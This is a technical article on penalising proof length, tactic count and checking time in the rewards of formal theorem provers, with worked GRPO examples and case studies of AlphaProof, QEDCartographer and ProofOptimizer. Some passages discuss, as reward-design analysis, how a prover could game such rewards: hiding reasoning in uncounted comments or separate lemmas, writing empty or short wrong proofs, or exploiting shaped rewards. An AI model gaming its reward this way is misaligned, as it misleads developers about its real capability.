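# Penalties on proof length, tactic count and checking time in the rewards of formal theorem provers

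## How formal provers are trained and what a proof costs

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write mathematical proofs as code and the computer checks every step. A formal theorem prover now usually means a language model that writes such code. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, each try gets a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the proof assistant accepts the proof, so a three-line proof gets the same reward as a four-thousand-line one. Some designs therefore subtract a penalty for the proof's length, its number of commands, its checking time or the amount of reasoning text the model produced beforehand. Most experiments so far have shortened existing proofs, and few have penalised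 a model in these ways while it was still learning to prove.

### From script to kernel

Lean rests on a correspondence between proofs and programs. Every theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type, as Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, puts it, so checking a proof comes down to checking types. Hardly anyone writes the terms by hand. People and models write tactics, commands that transform or close a proof goal, and Lean assembles the term from them. Here is a theorem with a proof of three tactics:

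```lean
theorem add_eq_double : ∀ a b : ℕ, a = b → a + b = 2 * b := by
  intro a b h
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The three lines after `by` are the proof script. Lean parses them, then runs them in order, a stage called elaboration. The first tactic, `intro a b h`, names the two numbers and the hypothesis that they are equal, leaving the goal `a + b = 2 * b`. Next, `rw [h]` rewrites `a` as `b`, and the goal becomes `b + b = 2 * b`. Finally, `ring` puts both sides in a common normal form and closes the goal. It is an automation tactic, meaning one that searches or computes by itself. During elaboration, Lean also records the proof state and any error at each tactic. Kim and Yun (2026) use that record as a training signal in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*.

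Each tactic leaves a piece of the proof term, the complete formal object that elaboration produces. For this theorem the term has roughly the following shape, with `r` standing for whatever `ring` built:

```lean
fun a b h => Eq.mpr (congrArg (fun x => (x + b = 2 * b)) h) r
```

The opening `fun a b h` comes from `intro`. The middle comes from `rw`, with `congrArg` turning the hypothesis into an equality between the old goal and the new one, and `Eq.mpr` using that equality to turn a proof of the new goal into a proof of the old one. The piece called `r` is by far the largest. It is a chain of library lemmas, with one or more for every step of the normalization, but it takes up only four letters in the script.

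The kernel, a small trusted program, then checks that the finished term has the type the theorem states. Tactics play no part at this stage, so a bug in `ring` could at worst produce a term that fails the check. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages so that one can cross-check another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

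Parsing takes almost no time. Elaboration usually takes the most, but how long depends on the tactic. `intro` does a small, fixed amount of work, `rw` has to find its pattern inside the goal, and a tactic that computes or searches can run until it reaches a limit. (Lean caps the work in units called heartbeats, and training set-ups add a timeout in seconds.) The kernel's share of the time grows with the size of the term and with any calculation the term leaves to it. That share is modest for most proofs, though some tactics leave nearly all the work to the kernel. In an example as small as this one, loading Mathlib, Lean's community library of formal mathematics, takes longer than all three stages together. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a study of shortening finished proofs, excludes loading from its timings because every proof has the same imports and caching makes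 the loading time vary.

Isabelle provides the same kind of guarantee differently. Its kernel defines a protected data type of theorems, and the only way to create a value of that type is to call one of the kernel's inference operations, such as instantiating a variable or applying an implication to its premise. Tactics such as `auto` and `metis` call these operations as they run, so the theorem exists when they finish. Isabelle can also record a proof term, but it doesn't have to. Without one, there is no finished object to check afterwards, and checking an Isabelle proof takes about as much computation as running its script. Scripts that expand into enormous terms are mainly a concern in Lean and Rocq.

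### Attempts, rewards and advantages

A prover starts as a language model that has already learned passable Lean from existing proofs. Further training needs only theorem statements, because the proof assistant checks the proofs the model writes. Some provers write one tactic at a time and receive the new goal before writing the next, while others write the whole script at once. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a whole-script prover that writes 32 candidate proofs for each theorem, each limited to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Each candidate gets a binary reward, with one fixed value if Lean validates the whole proof and a lower one otherwise. A timeout counts as failure.

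Lean's output in that system included warnings as well as a verdict, and some of the warnings were about unnecessary or redundant steps. Zhang and colleagues ignored the warnings whenever the whole proof passed, so the reward left out an available measure of waste. Kim and Yun's finer-grained scheme also ignores waste in accepted proofs. It scores tactics before the first error in a failed proof differently from those after it, but it gives every tactic in an accepted proof the full score of 1, including any that did nothing.

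Expert iteration is the simplest way to learn from such verdicts. The model attempts a large collection of statements, and the developers fine-tune it on the proofs that pass. The improved model then attempts the collection again and proves some statements it couldn't prove before. If several proofs of one theorem pass, the developers can keep only the shortest, which trains the model to favor short proofs without changing the reward. Gu and colleagues select proofs this way, though their model learns to rewrite existing proofs, not to find new ones.

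The other common method learns from failures as well. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same theorem. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group-relative advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$, so each accepted proof has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Some variants, including Gu and colleagues', skip the division,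 so rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

The formula has two consequences that matter once the reward includes a penalty. If all 32 attempts pass, or all fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem. And the eight accepted proofs in the example have identical advantages, even if one is the three-line proof above and another is a roundabout proof of four hundred lines.

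Not all provers are trained with GRPO. ByteDance's two Seed-Prover systems use VAPO, a related method in which a second network estimates the expected reward, but their rewards are just as coarse. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise, and adds a format penalty that pushes the model to state and prove some lemmas before it starts on the main theorem. Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), uses rewards of +1 and −1.

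### Four things to charge for

Of the proof properties that a reward can penalize, written length is the most studied. Researchers can measure it in lines, characters or tokens. Lines are easy to count, but the count is easily distorted because a script can pack several tactics into one line. Character counts increase with long names. Gu and colleagues count tokens with a tokenizer made for Lean, which ignores comments and line breaks and does not penalize long identifiers. Apart from checking time, they want shorter proofs because people find long ones hard to follow and models may learn less from convoluted examples.

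The number of tactic calls in a proof is only loosely related to its length. In Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, a repository of the company's prover's solutions to a North American undergraduate competition, the proof of problem A5 has 2,054 lines and 3,074 tactics, while that of B2 has 417 lines and 325 tactics. A penalty per tactic is meant to encourage arguments with fewer steps, again for the sake of readers and of the models that later train on them. The penalty is the same for a single rewrite as for a long automatic search, since each counts as one tactic.

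Slow checking is a burden on whoever runs the proof assistant. During training, they have to check every attempt, including failures. In a library, they have to recheck proofs at every rebuild, which is why Gu and colleagues single out slow proofs as a problem for Mathlib. Faster proofs reduce this burden, but the faster of two proofs is not necessarily easier to read.

The last of the four is the long natural-language reasoning, outside the proof itself, that current provers write before and between pieces of Lean. Whoever runs the model pays for each token of it, and a penalty on that text is meant to make inference cheaper. Some of the saving may come without a penalty. Over the training run in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to about 17,000 and from roughly 15 tool calls to 10, although the reward contained no term for either. Accuracy on the training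 problems rose over the same run from around 50% to nearly 90%. Failed attempts tend to run until they hit a limit, so part of the shrinkage may come from having fewer failures. Whatever the cause, an experiment with a reasoning penalty needs a control run without one.

### How long the proofs have become

Proof length mattered little while provers solved exercises in a dozen lines. It began to matter in July 2025, when ByteDance's Seed-Prover produced formal proofs for five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), including one for Problem 1 that came after the deadline. Gu and colleagues report that the Lean proof of Problem 1 has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 were also long, at 2,000 and 4,000 lines respectively, according to ByteDance's *Seed Prover Announcement* on the Lean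 community's chat server.

Gu and colleagues argue that models trained only for correctness produce proofs that are correct but bloated, with heavier automation than a step needs. A binary reward permits such proofs, but it is less clear whether it is the main cause, because Seed-Prover's search procedure also favours long proofs. Problem 1 needed the system's heaviest setting, in which the model proposes some 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each, and collects thousands of proved lemmas over several days. The system then ranks the lemmas and gives the best few hundred to the model for the final proof. One ranking criterion is proof length, with longer proofs ranked higher, and the system discards lemmas with short proofs as unlikely to help. A final proof built from the remaining lemmas could well be long under any reward.

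In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison between leading provers at the start of 2026. They took the proofs that four systems found for the twelve problems of the December 2025 Putnam competition, removed comments and blank lines, and counted what was left. The medians below are calculated from their counts for only the ten problems that all four systems solved.

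| Prover | Solved (of 12) | Shortest proof (lines) | Median on the shared ten | Longest proof (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | 45 | 159 | 291 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 292 | 514 | 3,263 |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 302 | 691 | 1,878 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 469 | 904 | 2,594 |

On problem B1, the four proofs take 223, 328, 1,179 and 849 lines, in the order of the table. Much of the length is therefore not needed to prove the theorem. Liu and colleagues attribute Aristotle's short proofs to its design. Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, develops a proof one step at a time by tree search (*Aristotle*, 2025), whereas the first Seed-Prover wrote whole proofs and revised them until Lean accepted them.

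Long proofs are probably not due to the prover's reward alone. Liu and colleagues built Numina-Lean-Agent by attaching Lean tools to a general coding agent, Claude Opus 4.5, and did no training of their own. Its proofs are still hundreds of lines long at best, and Liu and colleagues concede that its code is sometimes overly long or poorly structured. Lean itself must account for part of the length. Writing about its 2,054-line proof of A5, Axiom (2026) points out that Lean needs every corner case spelled out, even in an argument a person would accept without them, and adds that the file could be pruned. Both seem to be true, and a length penalty could at most remove the lines that Lean doesn't need.

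Public rankings give developers little reason to shorten proofs. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes the January 2026 leaderboard of PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems. The leaderboard lists the number of problems solved and the computing budget, but not proof length. Aleph Prover leads with 668 solved, at an average of $68 a problem. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct solution and does not measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

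Formal proofs in research mathematics have since become much longer. AxiomProver's proof of the main estimate in *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) takes about 3,500 lines, more than 1,000 of them for a classical theorem that the argument uses. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company's agents turned some 7,654 pages of algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean, though these form a library rather than one proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines, made with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared full confidence in the result the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge admits that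 he does not yet understand all the arguments in the proof, and researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations short enough for specialists to follow.

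## How a cost term changes what a prover learns

A cost term is the part of a reward that falls as a proof gets longer, uses more tactics, takes longer to check or follows more reasoning text. It allows accepted proofs to receive different rewards, whereas a binary reward scores them all the same. It can also change which theorems the model proves at all, because a reward that combines success and lower cost allows the model to trade some of one for the other. How harmful that trade is depends on the form and size of the penalty and on how the training method turns rewards into advantages.

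### Forms of the charge

Let $C$ be the quantity penalized in an attempt, measured in the developers' chosen unit, $\lambda$ the penalty per unit, and $n$ the number of tactics. The common designs are as follows.

| Form | What an accepted proof earns | What a failure earns |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on every attempt | $1-\lambda C$ | $-\lambda C$ |
| Success-gated penalty | $1-\lambda C$ | $0$ |
| Fixed charge per step | $-n$ | minus the tactics tried before the limit |
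| Discount factor | $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ just below 1 | $0$ |
| Relative saving over an earlier proof of cost $C_0$ | $(C_0-C)/C_0$ | $0$ |
| Selection of the shortest proof | a place in the training data, if no accepted proof is shorter | nothing |

Penalizing every attempt, including failures, can teach a model to stop attempting the hard theorems it still has to learn. Suppose a successful proof earns a reward of 1, each tactic carries a penalty of 0.01, and the model proves a theorem in one of every twenty attempts, using 10 tactics each time. The average reward for a full attempt is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, while an empty proof gets 0, so training favors the empty proof. There is still a reasonable argument for penalizing failures, since they also use checking time and reasoning text.

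A success-gated penalty applies only to proofs the checker has accepted. Every failure earns 0, so an empty proof earns no more than a serious attempt that fails. The penalty must still be small enough for the longest proofs the developers want to keep. At 0.01 per tactic, AxiomProver's 3,074-tactic proof of Putnam problem A5 would earn about −30, and the model would earn more by failing.

With a fixed penalty per step, the model gets no separate reward for success. Each tactic subtracts 1 from its score until the proof is complete, so it scores highest by finishing in as few tactics as possible. This works only if an attempt can't end early without a proof, or if the developers keep failed attempts out of training. Otherwise the model would score higher by quitting after two tactics (−2) than by proving the theorem in ten (−10).

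Some rewards for single tactics don't favour short proofs. Kim and Yun interpret their tactic-level scores as an approximation of potential-based shaping, which rewards each step by the change in some measure of progress. Their measure is the probability that the partial proof can still be completed. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one. If the probability starts at 0.3 and ends at 1, the total is 0.7 whether the proof has five tactics or fifty. With a reward of −1 per tactic, by contrast, every extra tactic lowers the total.

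A discount factor also reduces a proof's reward with each tactic, but by multiplication. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a proof of 40 tactics receives a reward of 0.67 and one of 400 receives 0.018. A proof of any length still receives more than a failure.

The relative-saving reward needs an existing proof, whose cost $C_0$ is the baseline. Cutting a proof from 400 tokens to 300 earns 0.25, and so does cutting one from 40 to 30, because the same proportional cut earns the same reward at any length. The reward suits models that rewrite finished proofs, and Gu and colleagues train theirs with a reward of this kind. It can't be used while a model is still searching for its first proof of a theorem, because there is no $C_0$ yet.

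Selection, the variant of expert iteration that keeps only the shortest proof, does not change the reward. The developers have no length penalty to tune, but they also cannot weigh how often the method behind the shortest proof succeeds.

### When the less reliable route earns more

Take a theorem that a model can prove in two ways. One is an explicit argument of 40 tactics, which the checker accepts in 90% of attempts. The other is a single call to an automation tactic, which it accepts in 60%. With a success-gated reward of $1-0.01n$, the two routes earn on average

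$$0.9\times(1-0.40)=0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times(1-0.01)=0.594.$$

With the penalty, the one-line call earns a higher average reward than the other route, so training moves the model towards it, even though it fails in 40% of attempts and the other route fails in 10%. Under a binary reward, the one-line call would average 0.6 and the other route 0.9, so training would favour the other route. A model that starts by using each route half the time proves the theorem in 75% of its attempts. If the penalty drives it to use only the one-line call, that falls to 60%.

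The two routes earn the same reward at a penalty of about 0.0085 per tactic, and the explicit argument earns more below that. If the explicit argument took 100 tactics, the break-even penalty would be about 0.0034, so a penalty that is harmless on short proofs can still be harmful on long ones. A discount factor of 0.99 also removes about 1% of the reward per tactic, but it leaves the explicit route narrowly ahead, at 0.602 against 0.594, because the discount compounds and the fortieth tactic reduces the reward by less than the first.

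How much harm this does depends on whether the model can predict when the call will work. Suppose instead that the call always works on 60% of theorems and always fails on the rest, and that the model can identify which are which. It could then use the call where it works and the explicit argument elsewhere. It would prove 96% of the theorems, more than with either method alone, and earn an average reward of 0.81. GRPO encourages this because it compares attempts at the same theorem, and where the call always fails, the explicit argument earns much more reward. Reliability suffers when the call's outcome varies between attempts at the same theorem, for instance because the model has to guess the hints that `nlinarith` needs. It can also suffer on new theorems if the model has learned a general habit of trying the one-line call.

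Selecting the shortest proof would give the one-line call an even bigger advantage. If the model makes 32 attempts, half by each route, about 14 explicit proofs and 10 one-line proofs pass. The shortest will almost certainly be a one-line call, so the developers would discard all 14 explicit proofs. With a gated penalty, they could at least have set the penalty's weight below 0.0085.

### How normalization magnifies a small penalty

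In GRPO, lowering the coefficient on a length penalty often does not weaken the pressure towards short proofs, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. The table shows two groups of four attempts with a success-gated reward of $1-0.001L$, where $L$ is the proof's length in tokens.

| Group | Rewards | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
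|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs of 40, 60, 80 and 100 tokens | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | +0.03, +0.01, −0.01, −0.03 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Valid proofs of 40 and 100 tokens, two failures | 0.96, 0.90, 0, 0 | +0.495, +0.435, −0.465, −0.465 | +1.06, +0.93, −1.00, −1.00 |

In the group where all four attempts pass, the coefficient meant to control the penalty's strength has no effect. A coefficient ten times smaller would shrink both the differences and the standard deviation tenfold, so the last column would stay the same. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it matters only when the coefficient is close to zero.

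In the mixed group, the advantages depend mostly on whether a proof succeeds. Both valid proofs have large positive advantages, which differ by only 0.13 despite the 60-token difference in length. When all four attempts pass, the advantages of the same two proofs differ by 2.68, about twenty times as much. The 100-token proof then gets a more negative advantage than a failed attempt gets in the mixed group. Training therefore makes a correct proof less likely because the model also wrote shorter ones.

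Under a binary reward, a model learns nothing from theorems it always proves. Once the reward includes a penalty, these theorems push the model most strongly towards shorter proofs. They also become more common as training succeeds. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing number of problems on which every attempt passed. In such a run, a small penalty might have little effect at first, then push strongly towards short proofs once most of the problems have become easy.

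Whether this happens depends on a filter that developers may have installed for other reasons. Ji and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only groups with at least one valid proof and at least one failure. Their reward has no cost term, so they lose nothing by dropping groups in which every attempt passes. In a run with a cost term, the same filter would remove the groups in which cost is the only signal. Suppose a run used their group size of 24 and a penalty of 0.001 per token, and valid proofs ranged from 40 to 100 tokens. A 60-token difference would then change the advantage by about 0.13 if 12 attempts passed and about 0.3 if 23 did. If all 24 passed and there were no filter, it would change the advantage by around 3.

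Leaving out the division also prevents the jump. The difference between the 40-token and the 100-token proof is then 0.06 in both groups of the table, and lowering the length penalty reduces the pressure to shorten proofs.

Normalization also makes a length penalty worse when the penalty applies to failed attempts. Four failed attempts of 40, 60, 80 and 100 tokens would get the same advantages as four valid proofs of those lengths, from +1.34 for the shortest to −1.34 for the longest. On theorems it cannot yet prove, the model would learn to write short wrong proofs. If the penalty applied only to successful proofs, all four attempts would get a reward of 0 and the group would have no effect.

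### AlphaProof's charge per tactic

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, is the best-known prover with a penalty in its reward. It builds proofs one tactic at a time by tree search. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, define its reward as −1 for each tactic, with no separate reward for success. If a proof doesn't branch, the return from any point in it is therefore minus the number of tactics remaining.

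Proofs usually branch. To prove "P and Q", for example, a tactic can split the goal into P and Q, and the prover then has to prove both. Hubert and colleagues calculate the return from the longest branch instead of adding up the tactics on all branches, to encourage splits into subgoals of balanced difficulty. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into branches of 20 and 2 tactics, and another splits it into three branches of 12. Counting the split itself, the first proof has 23 tactics and a return of −21, while the second has 37 tactics but a better return of −13.

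Because the penalty depends only on the longest branch, it gives the prover an incentive to find a shallow proof, although Hubert and colleagues describe it as an incentive to find the shortest one. Extra tactics on a side branch do not increase the penalty until that branch becomes the longest.

AlphaProof's per-tactic penalty also affects the model less directly than a penalty in GRPO does. Its network has one output that suggests tactics and another that estimates the return. The search converts an estimate of $n$ remaining tactics into a score of $\gamma^{\,n-1}$, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a tactic that would finish the proof scores 1 and one that starts a 40-tactic route scores 0.68. The search favours tactics with high scores and stops at the first complete proof. The network then learns to imitate the tactics in that proof and to predict the return at each of its goals. It doesn't learn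 from failed attempts, so it is never rewarded for giving up early. Because it learns tactics only by imitation, a long accepted proof gets no negative advantage either.

AlphaProof rarely trains on theorems it has already mastered. According to the paper's supplement, Hubert and colleagues give a problem a selection weight of 1 while its results are mixed and 0.001 after twelve successful attempts in a row. This limits how often the prover returns to easy proofs to shorten them, much as DAPO's filter does.

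The supplement also contains a proof showing that tactic count can be a poor measure of a proof's complexity. It solves Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO, an inequality in four variables, in two tactics. One applies Mathlib's inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, with five calls to the automation tactic `linarith` inside its arguments, and the other calls `nlinarith` with a list of hints. AlphaProof's reward gives the whole proof a penalty of 2. This penalty may not be the cause of the style. A tree search reaches a proof of two dense tactics sooner than one of twenty simple ones, so it would tend to find such proofs even without the penalty.

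### Proof length in earlier provers

OpenAI used an estimate of proof length to guide proof search several years before the AlphaProof paper. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used expert iteration to train a model to suggest Lean tactics and predict how many tactics a goal's proof would need. The prediction was one of eleven labels. Label 0 meant that the search had failed to prove the goal, 1 meant a proof of more than 20 tactics, and 2 to 10 covered shorter proofs, with 10 for the shortest. A compound tactic counted as one. The search took the average of the labels weighted by the model's probabilities, scaled it to between 0 and 1, and worked on the goals with the highest values first.

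This average mixes the chance of success with length, much as a success-gated reward does. If the model assigns a goal a 50% chance of having a one-tactic proof and a 50% chance of having no proof, the goal gets a value of 0.5. A goal that certainly has a 15-tactic proof gets about 0.4, so the search tries the riskier goal first. This mistake is less serious in a search than in a trained policy, because the search can return to the safer goal if it has budget left.

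Polu and colleagues compared this objective with an older one, in which the model predicted only whether the search would prove the goal. With one attempt per theorem, the system proved 56.3% of held-out Mathlib theorems with the new objective and 55.6% with the old one. On the competition problems of the miniF2F benchmark, the rates were 28.5% and 28.3%. These gains are small, so the safest reading is that predicting length did no harm. Polu and colleagues also expected the new objective to lead the system to shorter proofs, but this comparison covers only success rates.

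Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, in *QEDCartographer*, did measure proof length. Their system writes proofs for Rocq and values a goal at $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of tactics its proof still needs. If several goals are open, it multiplies their values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal one tactic from completion is worth 0.9, a goal five tactics away is worth 0.59, and the two together are worth 0.53, which is $0.9^6$. Multiplying values adds up the tactics on all the branches, so this cost covers the whole proof and not just its longest branch. During training, the target value of a goal $s$ is

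$$V(s)=\max_a\;\gamma\prod_{s'\in f(s,a)}V(s'),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the set of goals left after tactic $a$. If the tactic leaves none, the product is 1 and the goal is worth $\gamma$, so the system needs no separate reward for finishing.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues chose this design to avoid hand-made intermediate rewards. A model rewarded for simplifying its goal might learn to run `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with "False" and usually makes it unprovable. A model penalized for errors might run the harmless `simpl` over and over. The product rule rewards neither habit. The model also can't gain by creating extra goals and then closing them, because every value is at most 1.

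QEDCartographer finds shorter proofs than Proverbot9001, an earlier prover with the same kind of tactic predictor. On the 2,174 theorems that both proved within the same budget, QEDCartographer's proofs averaged 5.86 tactics and Proverbot9001's about 7.9, a reduction of 26%. QEDCartographer's proof was shorter for 68% of these theorems and longer for 2%. It also proved more theorems overall, 2,445 against 2,259.

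The discount factor can explain only part of the difference in proof length, because the two provers also search differently. Proverbot9001 follows one line of proof as deep as it can before it backtracks. QEDCartographer uses A* search, which favors short proofs because it ranks partial proofs by the number of tactics used so far plus the estimated number remaining. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tried four values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.99 and found no significant effect on proof length or on the number of theorems proved. The averages differed in the expected direction, with 7.2 tactics and 94 theorems at 0.5 and 8.5 tactics and 99 theorems at 0.99, but four values are too few to show whether $\gamma$ has an effect. One reason to expect none is that A* search converts each value estimate back into a number of tactics by taking its logarithm to base $\gamma$. If the estimates are accurate,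 that number is the same for any $\gamma$.

The clearest sign that preferring short proofs can make a prover stronger comes from an experiment on which proofs to train on. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues used a tree search that can find several proofs of one theorem. They trained some versions of their model on all the proofs found and others only on the minimal proof, and did the same for the intermediate goals the search solved along the way. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved.

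| Training data | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4 | 54.8 | 37.5 |
| Minimal proof of the theorem | 68.6 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2 | 57.2 | 40.6 |
| Minimal proof of every solved goal | 65.0 | 58.8 | 78.1 |

Training on minimal proofs gave better results than training on all proofs in every comparison, and it nearly doubled the success rate on Equations. Each figure comes from a single training run, but differences of thirty points are unlikely to be due to chance. Minimal proofs probably work better because the full set contains many unnecessary steps, which the model learns to imitate.

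It is less clear that the result carries over to Lean. Metamath is a proof language without Lean's high-level tactics, and Equations is a small environment in which the model manipulates formulas by simple rules. In both, a proof with fewer steps contains less work, because a model can't shorten it by using a powerful automation tactic. For Lean, Lample and colleagues chose the proof whose tactics took the least processor time instead of the one with the fewest steps. Processor time includes the work done inside an automation tactic, but their comparison of minimal proofs with all proofs doesn't include Lean.

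### When a cost term stays a tie-breaker

A penalty is most defensible when it is used to choose between proofs that are otherwise equally good. If removing a redundant step has no effect on success, a small penalty trains the prover to leave it out.

One penalty in AlphaProof can only break ties. When different tactics lead to the same proof state during the search, AlphaProof keeps the one with the lowest weighted sum of text length and execution time. The same goals remain whichever tactic it keeps, so the choice can't make a provable goal unreachable.

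A charge on whole proofs has no such guarantee, but developers can work out how much success they are putting at risk. Suppose they gate the penalty on success and scale the cost so that $c$ runs from 0 for the cheapest possible proof to 1 for the most expensive. An accepted proof then earns $1-\varepsilon c$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, every accepted proof earns more than a failure. For a route that succeeds with probability $p_A$ to beat a less reliable route with probability $p_B$, even when the reliable one has the highest possible cost and the other costs nothing, the condition is

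$$\varepsilon < 1-\frac{p_B}{p_A}.$$

With success rates of 90% and 60%, $\varepsilon$ has to stay below one third. The explicit argument in the earlier example lost because its penalty was 0.40. With rates of 90% and 88%, the limit is about 0.02. Any positive $\varepsilon$ can favor the less reliable approach if the success rates are close enough, so the developers have to decide how much of a drop in success rate they would accept for a proof with a smaller penalty.

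Designers who choose a small cost weight $\varepsilon$ also have to make sure that the training method doesn't undo that choice. If the method divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, it will magnify even a tiny $\varepsilon$ when every attempt in the group passes. Filtering out such groups protects the success rate, but it also removes most of the real ties, and efficiency matters most on theorems that the model always proves. Leaving out the division seems better, because it keeps those groups in training and the cost signal small.

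Even a small penalty may have a larger effect late in training. Common optimizers such as Adam divide their updates by the recent size of the gradients, so when few theorems still produce a gradient from success or failure, a small gradient from the penalty can produce updates of ordinary size. A benchmark that allows many attempts per theorem could easily hide a resulting drop in the success rate. If the success rate of a single attempt fell from 90% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts would still be above 99.9%. Developers therefore need to track single-attempt success on theorems outside the training set.

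A small $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty from outweighing success, but it doesn't affect which of two equally reliable proofs gets the higher reward. If an explicit argument and a one-line automation call both succeed every time, any penalty per tactic or per token favours the call, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A penalty on checking time might favour the explicit argument instead. So once $\varepsilon$ is small enough to protect success, the choice of what to penalise determines what kind of proof the model learns to write.

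## Penalties on the length of the written proof

Nearly all the experiments on written length use models that rewrite finished proofs, and Gu and colleagues ran the most comprehensive one. Their model, ProofOptimizer, receives a valid Lean proof and tries to write a shorter proof of the same theorem. Results from rewriting apply only partly to provers, because a failed rewrite wastes some computing time but keeps the original proof, while a prover that fails because of a length penalty leaves the theorem unproved.

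### What a token count leaves free

The length measure is a short Python program. It drops everything up to the first `:= by`, which removes the theorem's statement, then deletes the comments and splits the rest into tokens. A run of letters, digits, underscores, dots and apostrophes is one token, so `Finset.sum_range_succ` costs as much as `h`. Every bracket, comma or other symbol is a token of its own, except that operators such as `:=` and `<;>` count once. Indentation and line breaks are free. (In the published code an empty line still counts as one token, so a comment on a line of its own isn't quite free.)

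One of the test problems gives the equations $3a+b+c=-3$, $a+3b+c=9$ and $a+b+3c=19$ and asks for a proof that $abc=-56$. The original proof has 214 tokens. It expresses $b$ and $c$ in terms of $a$, works out all three values and multiplies them. ProofOptimizer's version has 11 tokens:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The first line has nine of the tokens, since the colon, the equals sign, the minus sign and `:=` each count as one. The other two lines are one token each. The values $b=2$ and $c=7$ no longer appear, so `nlinarith` has to work out the product without them.

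The measure therefore leaves out the work done inside an automation tactic. A call to `nlinarith` is one token whether it finishes at once or runs for a minute. Hints do add tokens, however, so a token count is stricter here than a tactic count. On an inequality from the 1983 IMO, ProofOptimizer cut the list of hints for `nlinarith` from 18 to 6, which reduces the token count but leaves the tactic count unchanged.

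If developers used this measure to train a prover, the obvious loophole would be comments, where the model could write its reasoning with almost no penalty. The model could also move intermediate claims into separate lemmas. The statement of a claim counts toward the length when it is inside a proof, but not when the claim is a separate lemma and the developers measure each theorem separately. Gu and colleagues measured Seed-Prover's long olympiad proofs this way, and they concede that the count ignores long or redundant lemma statements. ProofOptimizer had little opportunity to exploit this, since its instructions were to leave the theorem and header unchanged.

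### The reward and the training

For an original proof of length $|x|$ and a rewrite of length $|y|$, ProofOptimizer's reward is the relative saving $(|x|-|y|)/|x|$, or 0 if the rewrite is invalid or longer than the original. The rewrite from 214 tokens to 11 would earn 0.95. In the October 2025 version by Gu and colleagues, the numerator is $|y|-|x|$, which would give every shorter proof a negative reward and teach the model not to shorten proofs. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 corrects the sign. Both versions describe the reward as the relative shortening, so the October formula is almost certainly a misprint.

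An exact copy of the original proof earns 0, the same as an invalid proof, so the model isn't penalized for risky rewrites that fail. A rewrite that shortens the proof by 60% but is valid only half the time averages 0.30, while one that always shortens it by 25% averages 0.25. Favoring the riskier rewrite is sensible for a proof shortener, because the user can fall back on the original.

Training a model to shorten proofs requires many proofs that can be shortened. Gu and colleagues started from written solutions to competition-style problems and had a model turn each one into a Lean outline with the details missing. They made each missing step a separate theorem, which gave 518,000 theorems. After they discarded those that a fixed series of automation tactics could prove, 307,000 remained. An existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 145,000 of these, with an average proof length of 334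 tokens. ProofOptimizer began as a general language model with 7 billion parameters, which Gu and colleagues first trained on about a billion tokens of Lean and related material.

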